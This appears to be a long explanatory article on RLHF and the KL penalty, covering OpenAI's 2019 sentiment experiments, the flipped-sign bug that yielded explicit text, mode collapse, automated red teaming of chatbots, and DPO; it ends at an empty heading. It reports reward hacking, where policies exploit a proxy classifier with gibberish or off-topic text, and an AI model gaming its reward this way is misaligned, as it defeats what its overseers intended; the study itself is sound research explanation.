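### Human choices against the classifier

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 5,000 human choices between continuations from the reference model. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to score highly on it. They did the same for a related task in which labellers picked the most vividly descriptive continuation. To compare two policies, three labellers judged the continuations for each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority decided.

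| Comparison | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 choices vs. untuned model | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| 5,000 choices vs. classifier-trained policy | 77% to 23% | – |
| 5,000 choices vs. 20,000 choices | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
| 5,000 choices before training vs. 5,000 including some during training | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

(The paper's introduction gives 86% for the comparison with the untuned model, which is the descriptiveness figure. The results table has 88% for sentiment, as does OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the work.)

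With 1,024 excerpts, chance alone can move these percentages by about three points either way, so the splits close to 50% are effectively ties. The researchers warned that two training runs with identical settings can produce different policies, a larger source of error that they couldn't estimate. This variation probably can't explain an 88% or 77% preference, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points.

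Using 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 made no clear difference. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000, and Ziegler and colleagues write in their conclusion that sentiment needs as few as 2,500.

This is surprising given how little the labellers agreed. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 44%, and two researchers 62%, compared with 25% by chance. Suppose that one continuation in each set of four is the happiest, and that mistakes fall evenly on the other three. Then 38% agreement means each labeller finds the happiest one about 56% of the time, and 62% agreement means each researcher finds it about 78% of the time. The calculation shows that the labels were noisy but still useful, though real sets won't be this tidy. Over thousands of choices, random mistakes largely cancel out and the shared preference for happy text remains.

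The number is also small compared with the 20,000 to 60,000 choices in the simulation, where the labeller never made a mistake, but the simulation's test was harder. Its policy had to score nearly as high on one classifier as a policy trained directly on that classifier, so the reward model had to learn the classifier's quirks. In the human experiment, labellers only had to prefer the result to the alternative. That experiment also used a larger GPT-2, which may have needed fewer examples.

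Collecting labels during training brought no gain either. The idea was to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's writing changed. In one version the researchers kept sending the policy's newest continuations to labellers, and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Labellers then preferred this version and the simpler one equally often. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because the style tasks need so little data. The penalty probably helped as well, since a policy held near 10 nats doesn't go far beyond the text that labellers have already judged. (On the paper's summarization tasks, fresh labels did matter.)

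The comparison with the classifier-trained policy is the most informative about proxy rewards. That policy also had the KL penalty and wrote readable English, but labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases. The printed samples suggest a reason. One excerpt is a tense scene in which a woman, Ailia, rises to her feet in front of a man, Gunnar, and the classifier-trained policy continues it with "I love this whole room." Another excerpt is about a local politician, and a continuation ends "I love that story. You should read it again." These sentences sound like product reviews, the kind of text the classifier was built to judge.

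The policy trained on human choices mostly stayed within the story. When three visitors arrive at a police station, for example, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them". But seven of the nine sentiment continuations the paper prints from this policy mention someone smiling, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained policy and none from the untuned model. Nine samples are too few to prove much, but a smile is an obvious way to make a scene from almost any book happier, and the KL penalty for adding one is as small as for the chatbots' polite phrases.

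The 77% also calls for caution because the labellers who judged the policies came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training data, a kind of evaluation that Ziegler and colleagues themselves call "perilous". If these labellers shared some odd preference, such as a weakness for smiles, the policy would have learned it and they would have rewarded it again in the final comparison. The result does show that 5,000 human choices captured these labellers' idea of happy text better than a classifier trained on a huge set of reviews, but not whether other readers would have liked the stories better.

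### The 2023 reproduction

OpenAI released its code and some of the human labels, and four years later three researchers rebuilt the experiment. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how they ran OpenAI's original program alongside their own rewrite. The two produced nearly identical learning curves on both the sentiment and the descriptiveness task. The comparison was difficult because the original program would run on only one type of rented machine, with eight large graphics processors, and some of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or disappeared. The team substituted similar public datasets.

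The matching curves confirm that, as OpenAI described, a policy trained by PPO with a KL penalty reliably learns to score higher on a reward model of human preferences, even in software written from scratch. The reproduction has no new human ratings and no run without the penalty, so it doesn't test the 88% and 77% preferences or the result that gibberish scored +8.0.

The results also depended on details that are easy to overlook, such as the temperature setting. When the team left it out of the probability calculation in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

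A subtler problem involved Adam, the standard algorithm for deciding how far to move each of a network's parameters. Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradients plus a small constant that keeps the steps from becoming too large. OpenAI had used TensorFlow and the new version used PyTorch, two software libraries that apply the constant slightly differently. The same setting therefore gives larger steps in PyTorch early in training. After two passes over the first batch of data, the largest increase in any token's probability was 1.8-fold in the new version, compared with 1.2-fold in OpenAI's.

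This hardly mattered with the smallest GPT-2, but with the largest, the KL divergence on the sentiment task spiked, reaching 17.5 nats in one run. Hugging Face gives the target as 6 nats for both style tasks (the original paper has 10 for sentiment), so this policy had drifted nearly three times as far as intended. The team took this as a sign of overoptimization, although their only evidence was the scores and the divergence. The automatic adjustment of β was too slow to prevent the spike, since at 2% per step β takes about 35 steps to double. A policy can therefore overshoot the KL target by a wide margin while the program steers toward it.

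The team had less success with summarization, where the reward went up but the summaries were poor. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a later version of the same article, includes a few of these summaries. Given a Reddit post by a pregnant woman who was thinking of removing relatives from her social media, one policy repeatedly wrote "We're dating now." The reward model scored this +2.09. The text's measured log ratio relative to the reference model was 19.45 nats, but with a β of about 0.03, the penalty subtracted only about 0.6 points, leaving a reward of +1.50.

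## Fluent text that was still wrong

The run without a KL penalty produced gibberish, which any reader could recognize as a failure. A policy can also fail while writing fluent English, and the best-known case comes from the same OpenAI project.

### The flipped sign

A refactor of the training code, which should have left its behavior unchanged, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A model meant to write happy continuations was instead trained to produce whatever labellers rated lowest, which under their instructions was sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt it was continuing was innocent.

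A reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this model stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the KL penalty. That sounds backwards, since a reversed penalty ought to reward drift. The explanation works if one reversal sat inside the other. The intended reward for a continuation was

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the policy gives the continuation and ρ is the probability the reference model gives it. Reversing all of R gives

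−r + β log(π / ρ)

which rewards low scores and also rewards drift. Drift is the easier of the two to increase, because the reference model gives some strings absurdly small probabilities, so the log ratio can grow very large. A policy trained on this would end up writing gibberish.

Now suppose that the bug had also reversed the penalty inside R, so that the program computed r + β log(π / ρ) before reversing the total. The result is

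−r − β log(π / ρ)

and the penalty counts against drift again. Only the score is still reversed, exactly as if someone had put a minus sign in front of r and changed nothing else.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Set β to 0.1 and take three policies. One writes happy scenes, with an average score of +2 and a KL divergence of 10 nats. Another writes explicit scenes (−3 and 15 nats), and the last writes gibberish (0 and 80 nats). Training favors the policy with the highest number in the row:

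| What the program computes | Happy scenes | Explicit scenes | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | +1.0 | −4.5 | −8.0 |
| Only the penalty reversed | +3.0 | −1.5 | +8.0 |
| Only the total reversed | −1.0 | +4.5 | +8.0 |
| Both reversed | −3.0 | +1.5 | −8.0 |

OpenAI hasn't published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated video, suggests that a researcher deleted a single minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. That explanation would fit, but the script presents it as a guess.

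The model trained toward negative sentiment wrote explicit scenes instead of sad ones because of the labellers' instructions. These ruled out explicit text "even if it expresses a positive attitude", but they had no such rule against sad text, such as a funeral scene. Explicit text therefore got the lowest scores, and the reversed training pushed the model toward it.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this, because a policy can change the subject without drifting far from the reference model. If one in n of the reference model's continuations is of a certain kind, a policy that writes only that kind, with the same relative probabilities, has a KL divergence of ln n. That is 6.9 nats for a kind of text that appears once in 1,000 continuations, and 9.2 nats for one in 10,000. The published sentiment runs had a target of 10 nats, which is enough for one in 22,000. GPT-2 had learned from web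 pages and novels, so explicit scenes were presumably common enough to fall within this range after many of the excerpts.

The KL penalty keeps the text fluent, but it can't correct a reward that favors the opposite of what people want, because it depends only on π and ρ, and neither contains any information about whether r is right. In this case the penalty arguably made things worse, since without it the bug would have produced harmless nonsense instead of what Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output".

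Human feedback didn't help either. The paper mentions "very low ratings" for explicit text, which suggests that the bug occurred while labellers still rated texts from 1 to 10. If they were rating this model's output during training, as assumed in the video script, each low rating would have made the reward model better at identifying what people disliked, and the reversed training would then have pushed the language model toward it more accurately.

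The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. A labeller reading the output could have seen at once that something was wrong, but could only respond with ratings, whose effect the bug had reversed.

### The wedding parties

Another OpenAI model apparently turned every story into a wedding, but the evidence is much weaker. It is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's coauthors. A researcher who writes as Janus retold it in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), introducing it with "It was something like this". The post includes no model samples or training settings.

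According to Janus, researchers at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party, whatever opening the researchers gave it. The story usually got there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. The researchers tried only openings from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

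This was probably not one of the runs in the 2019 paper. Its 24-token continuations were hardly long enough for a story to reach a wedding, let alone end and give way to another story. It's unclear whether the run had a KL penalty. A weak penalty seems more likely than none, given what the classifier-trained policy wrote without one. But the text could have stayed readable because the reward model gave gibberish low scores or because training stopped early.

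If the account is accurate, the reward model wasn't badly wrong about any single text, since most readers would agree that a wedding scene is positive. It only had to score weddings slightly higher than reunions, recoveries or other good news. Because it scored each story separately, repeating weddings across stories didn't lower the reward.

Janus was most interested in the section break. The sentence after a break doesn't have to follow from the earlier text, so Janus compared using a break to power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving toward a position from which more outcomes are possible. Janus predicted that the model would use breaks more often as optimization increased, and when an opening offered no short, believable route to a wedding.

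The first prediction doesn't require power-seeking, because a KL penalty would have the same effect. Novels are full of section breaks, and the scene after one can be about almost anything. Suppose that after a tense scene, the reference model gives a section break a probability of 1 in 200, and a wedding after the break a probability of 1 in 500. A policy that always took this route would have a divergence of about 11.5 nats. If the reference model gave a direct turn to a wedding a probability of one in a million, a policy that always made that turn would have a divergence of about 13.8 nats. Both routes reach the same reward, so the KL penalty would favor the section break.

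### The correction to the post

The anecdote is a small part of Janus's post, which is mostly about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to developers. Asked "are bugs real?", the model answered almost identically every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favored a few numbers, such as 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers soon became incoherent. Janus blamed RLHF for this sameness and named it in the post's original title.

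But OpenAI had not trained the model that way. Janus corrected the claim later that month in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), citing several credible sources. A commenter then pointed to OpenAI's description of its models, which gives the method as "FeedME". FeedME is supervised training on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model.

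RLHF could still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up its behavior from them. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained them.

The correction doesn't affect the wedding anecdote, which concerns a different model and which Janus continued to cite as evidence that RLHF can cause this kind of sameness. But it does remove the best-documented example in the post, and it suggests that supervised training on top-rated outputs may also narrow a model's answers, even without reinforcement learning.

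### Measured loss of variety

A DeepMind experiment described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is a better source of measurements, although it had a different purpose. The researchers wanted to find out what makes a chatbot reply offensively, so that developers could fix such failures before release. They trained a second language model to write test questions. A classifier estimated the probability that each chatbot reply was offensive, and the second model received more reward when that probability was higher.

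The question writer was a version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, and they used the resulting model as the reference model. Any output without a question mark got a fixed reward of −3. The KL penalty was meant to keep training from "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation", whereas Ziegler and colleagues used it mainly to keep the text coherent.

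Perez and colleagues tried three penalty strengths. They weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement learning term by 1 − α, so the equivalent penalty coefficient β is roughly α / (1 − α). The α values were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which correspond to β values of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

They then used Self-BLEU to measure how alike the questions were. It compares each question with 1,000 others from the same source using BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation, so a higher score means more repetition. They also calculated the share of all three-word sequences that were unique and the entropy of the word sequences, which is higher when the wording is more varied.

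| Source of the questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| β about 0.67 | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| β about 0.54 | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| β about 0.43 | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Human adversaries | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

With the strongest penalty, training barely reduced variety. Lowering β by about a fifth nearly halved the share of unique sequences, and that one change accounted for most of the total drop in variety. Each setting has only one result, so the exact point where variety drops may be partly due to chance, but all three measures rank the settings in the same order.

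With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" This question is fluent English and might be useful to a tester once, but a test set made up mostly of such questions leaves many other possible failures untested.

The experiment doesn't show that questions about invisibility were the best option available. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own samples, so a pattern that does well early appears more often in later rounds, and the policy tries fewer alternatives. It can therefore settle on a pattern that works even if a better one exists. OpenAI's wedding model may have done the same.

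A stronger KL penalty is one remedy, but it also limits the reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the penalty and adds a novelty reward and an entropy bonus. Keeping the penalty matters, because when Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus without it, they got more varied gibberish.

### Three kinds of failure

These cases and the gibberish from the run without a penalty had different causes. The classifier scored the gibberish too high. The scores for weddings were reasonable, but training concentrated on one kind of happy scene. With the flipped sign, the error was in how the program used the reward model's scores, which could have been perfectly accurate.

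| | Fooled classifier | True but narrow maximum | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gibberish scored +8.0 | Weddings | The flipped sign |
| How a reader would notice | From one output | From a batch of outputs | From one output |
| Effect of a more accurate reward model | Removes the cause | Little, since the scores were already fair | None, or a more exact search for bad text |
| Effect of a stronger KL penalty | Makes gibberish too costly | Preserves more variety | Weakens the effect but leaves the direction wrong |

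In practice the categories overlap. The classifier-trained policy wrote fluent, review-like sentences, but the classifier still overrated them. The "invisible" questions look like a narrow maximum, but Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate, so some of the replies that earned the reward may not have been offensive. The wedding model's target was also slightly wrong, because a reader who begins a story about a shipwreck probably wants to know what happened to the ship, and a reward for positive sentiment alone does not train a policy to include that.

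## How the KL penalty works

Whether the KL penalty prevents a failure depends on how much extra reward the failure earns, how improbable it is under the reference model, and how large β is. A short formula combines these three quantities and shows why the penalty can rule out gibberish but still allow text about weddings.

### The modified reward

During training, the policy earns a modified reward for each continuation y of an excerpt x:

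R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here r is the score from the classifier or reward model, π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. The logarithm averages out to the KL divergence over many of the policy's own samples, so the average of R is the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

The logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so the program can charge the penalty token by token. Hugging Face illustrates this with the phrase "usually, he would", using GPT-2's log probabilities and a made-up update. Suppose that β is 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code, and that the finished text scores 0.4:

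| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Difference | Reward for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| "he" | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| "would" | −3.87 | −3.23 | +0.64 | 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30 |

The score is added only at the last token. The KL penalty slightly raises the reward for the comma and for "he", because the update made them less likely, and lowers it for "would", which the update made more likely. The total reward is 0.36 instead of 0.40. The penalty can be negative for a single continuation, although its true average over the policy's samples can't be.

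Unlike an ordinary reward, R depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the policy does. In principle, this adds an extra term to the calculation of each update. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this term averages to zero because probabilities must add up to one. A program can therefore treat R as an ordinary reward.

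A KL penalty is only safe if it is applied in the right place in the code. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) studied models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. It found that a formula can estimate the KL divergence correctly on average and still give updates that are wrong on average, depending on how the code uses it. Setups with wrong updates sometimes made training unstable or caused it to collapse, and setups with correct updates produced better models.

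### Deriving the best policy

Suppose the policy could be any probability distribution at all. The one with the highest average R is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ × exp(r / β) over all possible continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Todorov's formula from control theory. Ziegler and colleagues state it without a derivation, but the proof takes only a few lines.

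Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for r gives

r = β log π* − β log ρ + β log Z.

Put this into the modified reward, and the two terms with log ρ cancel:

R = β log Z − β log(π / π*).

Averaging over the policy's samples then gives

average R = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the average is highest when π equals π*.

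In the proof, the penalty measures the trained model's divergence from the reference model ρ, while training as a whole reduces its divergence from π*, which lies between the reference model and the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that a real network, which can't represent every distribution, can at best get as close to π* as its parameters allow.

Computing π* directly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible 24-token continuations. Ziegler and colleagues estimated π* for their reward curves by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r / β). This works only for small divergences. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from π* appears about once in 22,000 samples from the reference model, and they couldn't draw enough samples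 for the larger divergences they tested.

Adding the same number to every score for an excerpt does not change π*, because Z absorbs it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore constrain the policy tightly under one reward and loosely under another. Comparing β between the classifier runs and the reward-model runs would mean little, since the two rewards have different scales, but their KL divergences can be compared because they are not measured in units of reward.

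### An invented example

Take four possible continuations of a story, with invented probabilities and with rewards on the log-odds scale. The last three columns show π* at three values of β, with its average reward and KL divergence in the bottom rows:

| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.3 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 0.9 | 0 | 54% | 0.05% | almost 0 |
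| Warm | about 0.1 | 2 | 45% | 4.3% | almost 0 |
| Wedding | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.9% | 95.6% | 0.001% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | 8 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 99.999% |
| Average reward | | | 0.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0.4 | 8.7 | 27.6 |

At β = 0.3, for instance, the wedding's weight is 0.0001 × exp(5 / 0.3), or about 1,731. The warm continuation's weight is 0.1 × exp(2 / 0.3), or about 79, and the other two weights total little more than 1. The wedding's share is therefore 1,731 out of about 1,811.

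One continuation becomes more likely than another when the difference in their rewards, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The wedding's reward is 3 higher than the warm continuation's, but its reference probability is 1,000 times lower, so it becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below 3 / ln 1,000, or 0.43. Gibberish has a reward 3 higher than the wedding's and a reference probability 100 million times lower, so it becomes more likely than the wedding only when β falls below 0.16.

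Gibberish's share rises abruptly as β falls, from only 3% at β = 0.2 to 83% at β = 0.15. A researcher who lowered β in small steps might see nothing wrong until a single step produced mostly gibberish. The "invisible" questions in DeepMind's red-teaming experiment spread similarly, with most of the loss of variety occurring between two neighbouring settings.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that π* approaches the reference model as β grows, and concentrates on the highest-scoring text with nonzero probability under the reference model as β approaches zero. Language models usually give every token some probability, so gibberish is extremely unlikely but not impossible, and with a small enough β a high score can outweigh its low probability.

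### Why an entropy bonus isn't enough

Since log(π / ρ) equals log π − log ρ, the penalty splits into the same two parts as in the music experiments, one rewarding variety and the other rewarding text that is likely under the reference model:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π) + average of log ρ(y | x)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this split as a lemma.

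With only the entropy part, the best policy is proportional to exp(r / β). The reference model no longer affects it, as if every string had been equally likely from the start. In the invented example at β = 1, gibberish then has a probability of 95%, the wedding continuation nearly 5%, and the two ordinary continuations 0.3% together. Under the full penalty at the same β, the probability of gibberish is about 2 in a billion.

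This is why Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish when they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus. They aimed for 30 nats of entropy, which a policy can reach by choosing evenly among about ten trillion continuations. Ten trillion high-scoring nonsense strings aren't hard to find among the 10^113 possible strings.

With only the log ρ part, as in the model called Q in *Sequence Tutor*, the best policy always writes the continuation with the highest r + β log ρ. In the example at β = 1, that is the neutral continuation. The warm one scores almost as high, and the best policy under the full penalty writes it 45% of the time.

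### Steering toward 10 nats

Researchers can't read the right β off the formula, because they don't know in advance how the rewards and reference probabilities of all possible texts are related. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a KL target finds it by trial and error. After each batch, the program calculates

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and +0.2

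new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 11 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. At 12 nats or more, the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. The cap keeps one unusual batch from changing β too much. β can still change a lot over a whole run, since 200 consecutive 2% increases multiply it by more than 50.

A divergence of 10 nats means that the logarithm of π / ρ averages 10 over the policy's samples. A typical continuation is thus e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Because this change is spread over 24 tokens, each token is on average only about 1.5 times as likely as before. The descriptiveness runs had a target of 6 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 400 for a whole continuation.

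The KL target applies to the average over a whole batch, so a policy can meet it and still drift much further from the reference model on some excerpts than on others, or occasionally write something very unlikely. In the invented example, a target of 10 nats gives a β of about 0.19, and π* then writes the wedding about 95% of the time and gibberish about 5% of the time.

When the divergence is below the target, the controller also pushes the policy away from the reference model. It lowers β, which reduces the penalty for drifting, whether or not the extra reward reflects better text. A KL target therefore pushes the divergence up to the target, whereas a KL limit would let the policy stay below it.

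### Three purposes

Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes:

- to act as an entropy bonus
- to keep the policy in the range where r is valid
- in the style tasks, to help define the task, by supplying the coherence and relevance that labellers weren't asked to judge

How well the penalty keeps r valid depends on the data r was trained on. The penalty should measure how far the generated text is from that data. It does so for the main reward models, because they were trained on the reference model's own continuations. But the classifier was trained on product reviews, and staying close to a reference model that writes fiction doesn't bring the text any closer to those.

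These tasks would need the KL penalty even if the reward model measured happiness perfectly. Suppose a jumble of joyful words really was the happiest possible text. It would still be a bad continuation, and only the penalty would count against it. Summarization is different because the labellers' instructions asked for summaries that made sense on their own, so the reward partly measured coherence. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

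A single β has to serve all three purposes, and the best value for one may be poor for another. In the invented example, a β of 0.3 is high enough to prevent gibberish, but the model still writes the wedding almost every time.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for π* is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r / β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, or updated distribution.

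Their example is a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive, with β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Sampling from the reference model and keeping each sample with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive would produce the same distribution without any training.

Much also depended on the choice of log odds as the sentiment reward. At β = 1, a log-probability reward gives a text rated 99.97% positive hardly more weight than one rated 88% positive, because a probability can't exceed 1. A log-odds reward gives it about 400 times as much. With log probabilities in the invented example, the warm continuation would have a probability of about 97% at β = 0.1, and gibberish about 3 in 100 billion. The classifier would be just as wrong about the gibberish, but its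 error would do far less damage. The drawback is that making text more than mildly positive would add little reward.

#### Collapse with a perfect reward

The penalty is needed even when nothing is wrong with the reward, because maximizing average reward alone leads to distribution collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration wouldn't prevent this, because even if training tried every possible text equally often, the best policy would still write only the top-scoring one.

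The argument assumes that the reward scores each text on its own, since a reward that scored a whole batch together could penalize repetition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, so it needs careful tuning.

How much variety the penalty preserves is disputed. Korbak and colleagues say it maintains the original model's fluency and diversity, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that it rules out collapse, in the sense that π* gives some probability to everything the reference model could write. This guarantee is weak, since the neutral continuation in the invented example at β = 0.1 has a probability of about 2 in 10^23 and in practice never appears.

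*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines π* itself. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, π* tends to be concentrated already under common settings, including a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. Equal rewards cancel in the formula, so if two answers earn the same reward and the reference model prefers one by 99 to 1, π* does too, whatever β is. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference model's variety but can't add to it.

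#### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is not a good framework for tuning language models. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning makes the text degenerate. With the penalty, its results are comparable to those of Generative Distributional Control, a method that matches a target distribution in a way that is not equivalent to maximizing a reward. They conclude that tuning succeeds because it moves the model toward a well-chosen target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is only one way to describe this process, correct only because researchers added the KL penalty to the reward.

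For the objective in the sentiment experiments, the two descriptions are mathematically the same and lead to the same updates. The reward is still essential because it determines the target. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to consider targets that no ordinary reward can express. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of requiring that half of all generated texts mention women. A reward that scores one text at a time can't enforce that rule, nor could it limit a story generator to one wedding in ten stories.

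Their experiments also show that a reinforcement learning technique can improve methods that match a target distribution. These methods suffer from noisy updates, as REINFORCE does. Subtracting an average value before each update, a remedy borrowed from REINFORCE, made training more stable and got better results from fewer samples.

The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. If gibberish dominates π*, a better training algorithm will only produce gibberish more reliably, so the researchers have to change the reward or β. The KL spike in Hugging Face's reproduction was a problem with reaching the target, caused by a change in the optimizer's arithmetic while the objective stayed the same.

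Korbak and colleagues concede several limits. They take the reward model as given, although it is always a proxy that a policy can exploit and reflects many choices about who labels the data and how. Their view offers little help in choosing β. It also didn't yet explain why average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2022.

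The formula for π* does give this pattern in a simple case. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Multiplying by exp(r / β) shifts the average reward up by σ² / β, at a KL divergence of σ² / (2β²). Combining the two gives

gain in reward = σ × √(2 KL).

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that σ was 1 for the reference model's continuations. If the scores had followed a bell curve, a KL divergence of 10 nats could have raised the average score by at most about 4.5 points, and doubling that gain would have taken 40 nats. This is only a partial explanation, because it describes policies that have reached π*, whereas Bai and colleagues measured policies that were still learning.

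### Reward against drift in film reviews

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence in a sentiment task much like OpenAI's. Their method, DPO, trains a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It does this by using the formula for π* backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be

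r = β log(π* / ρ) + β log Z.

Z is the same for any two continuations of one excerpt, so it cancels when they are compared, and nobody has to calculate it. The difference in reward depends only on how much the policy has changed the odds between them. In the invented example, the warm continuation is 1,000 times as likely as the wedding under the reference model. Under π* at β = 0.3, the wedding is about 22 times as likely as the warm continuation. The odds have changed by a factor of about 22,000, whose natural logarithm is about 10, and 0.3 × 10 equals the difference in reward, 5 − 2 = 3.

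DPO then converts the difference into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first text. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the policy so that these predictions fit the recorded choices. Each update makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

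For the sentiment task, the policy completed film reviews from their opening words. The reference model was GPT-2-large, trained further on IMDb reviews. The researchers used a sentiment classifier instead of a human judge and labeled the completion it rated more positive in each pair as the preferred one. They could therefore measure the true reward exactly, as in OpenAI's mock sentiment task.

"Direct Preference Optimization" compares 22 policies trained with several methods and different amounts of restraint. The PPO runs used KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. After every 100 training steps, each policy was measured for average reward and KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward each method gets for a given amount of drift. This is a fairer comparison than reward alone because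 a policy can often raise its reward just by drifting further.

DPO got the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, although DPO trained only on which completion in each pair was preferred. Both methods have the same optimum, so the gap must come from how well they approach it. This fits OpenAI's earlier result that PPO fell well short of the best possible reward after 2 million episodes. Some of the drift that researchers accepted in 2019 to get more positive text was therefore probably due to inefficient training.

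The comparison measured how well each method optimized the reward, not how good the reviews were. The same classifier supplied the preferences and scored the results, and the researchers used no human ratings for this task, so a policy that exploited the classifier would have looked successful. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization appears in DPO, and asked whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was an example of it.

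## From sentiment scores to learned human preferences

A sentiment classifier can score any text a policy writes, so researchers could check the film-review results automatically. No simple program can judge whether a summary is accurate or an answer is useful, so the reward for those tasks has to come from people's choices. OpenAI tried this in the same 2019 paper as its sentiment experiments, with much less success.

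### Summaries that copied their sources

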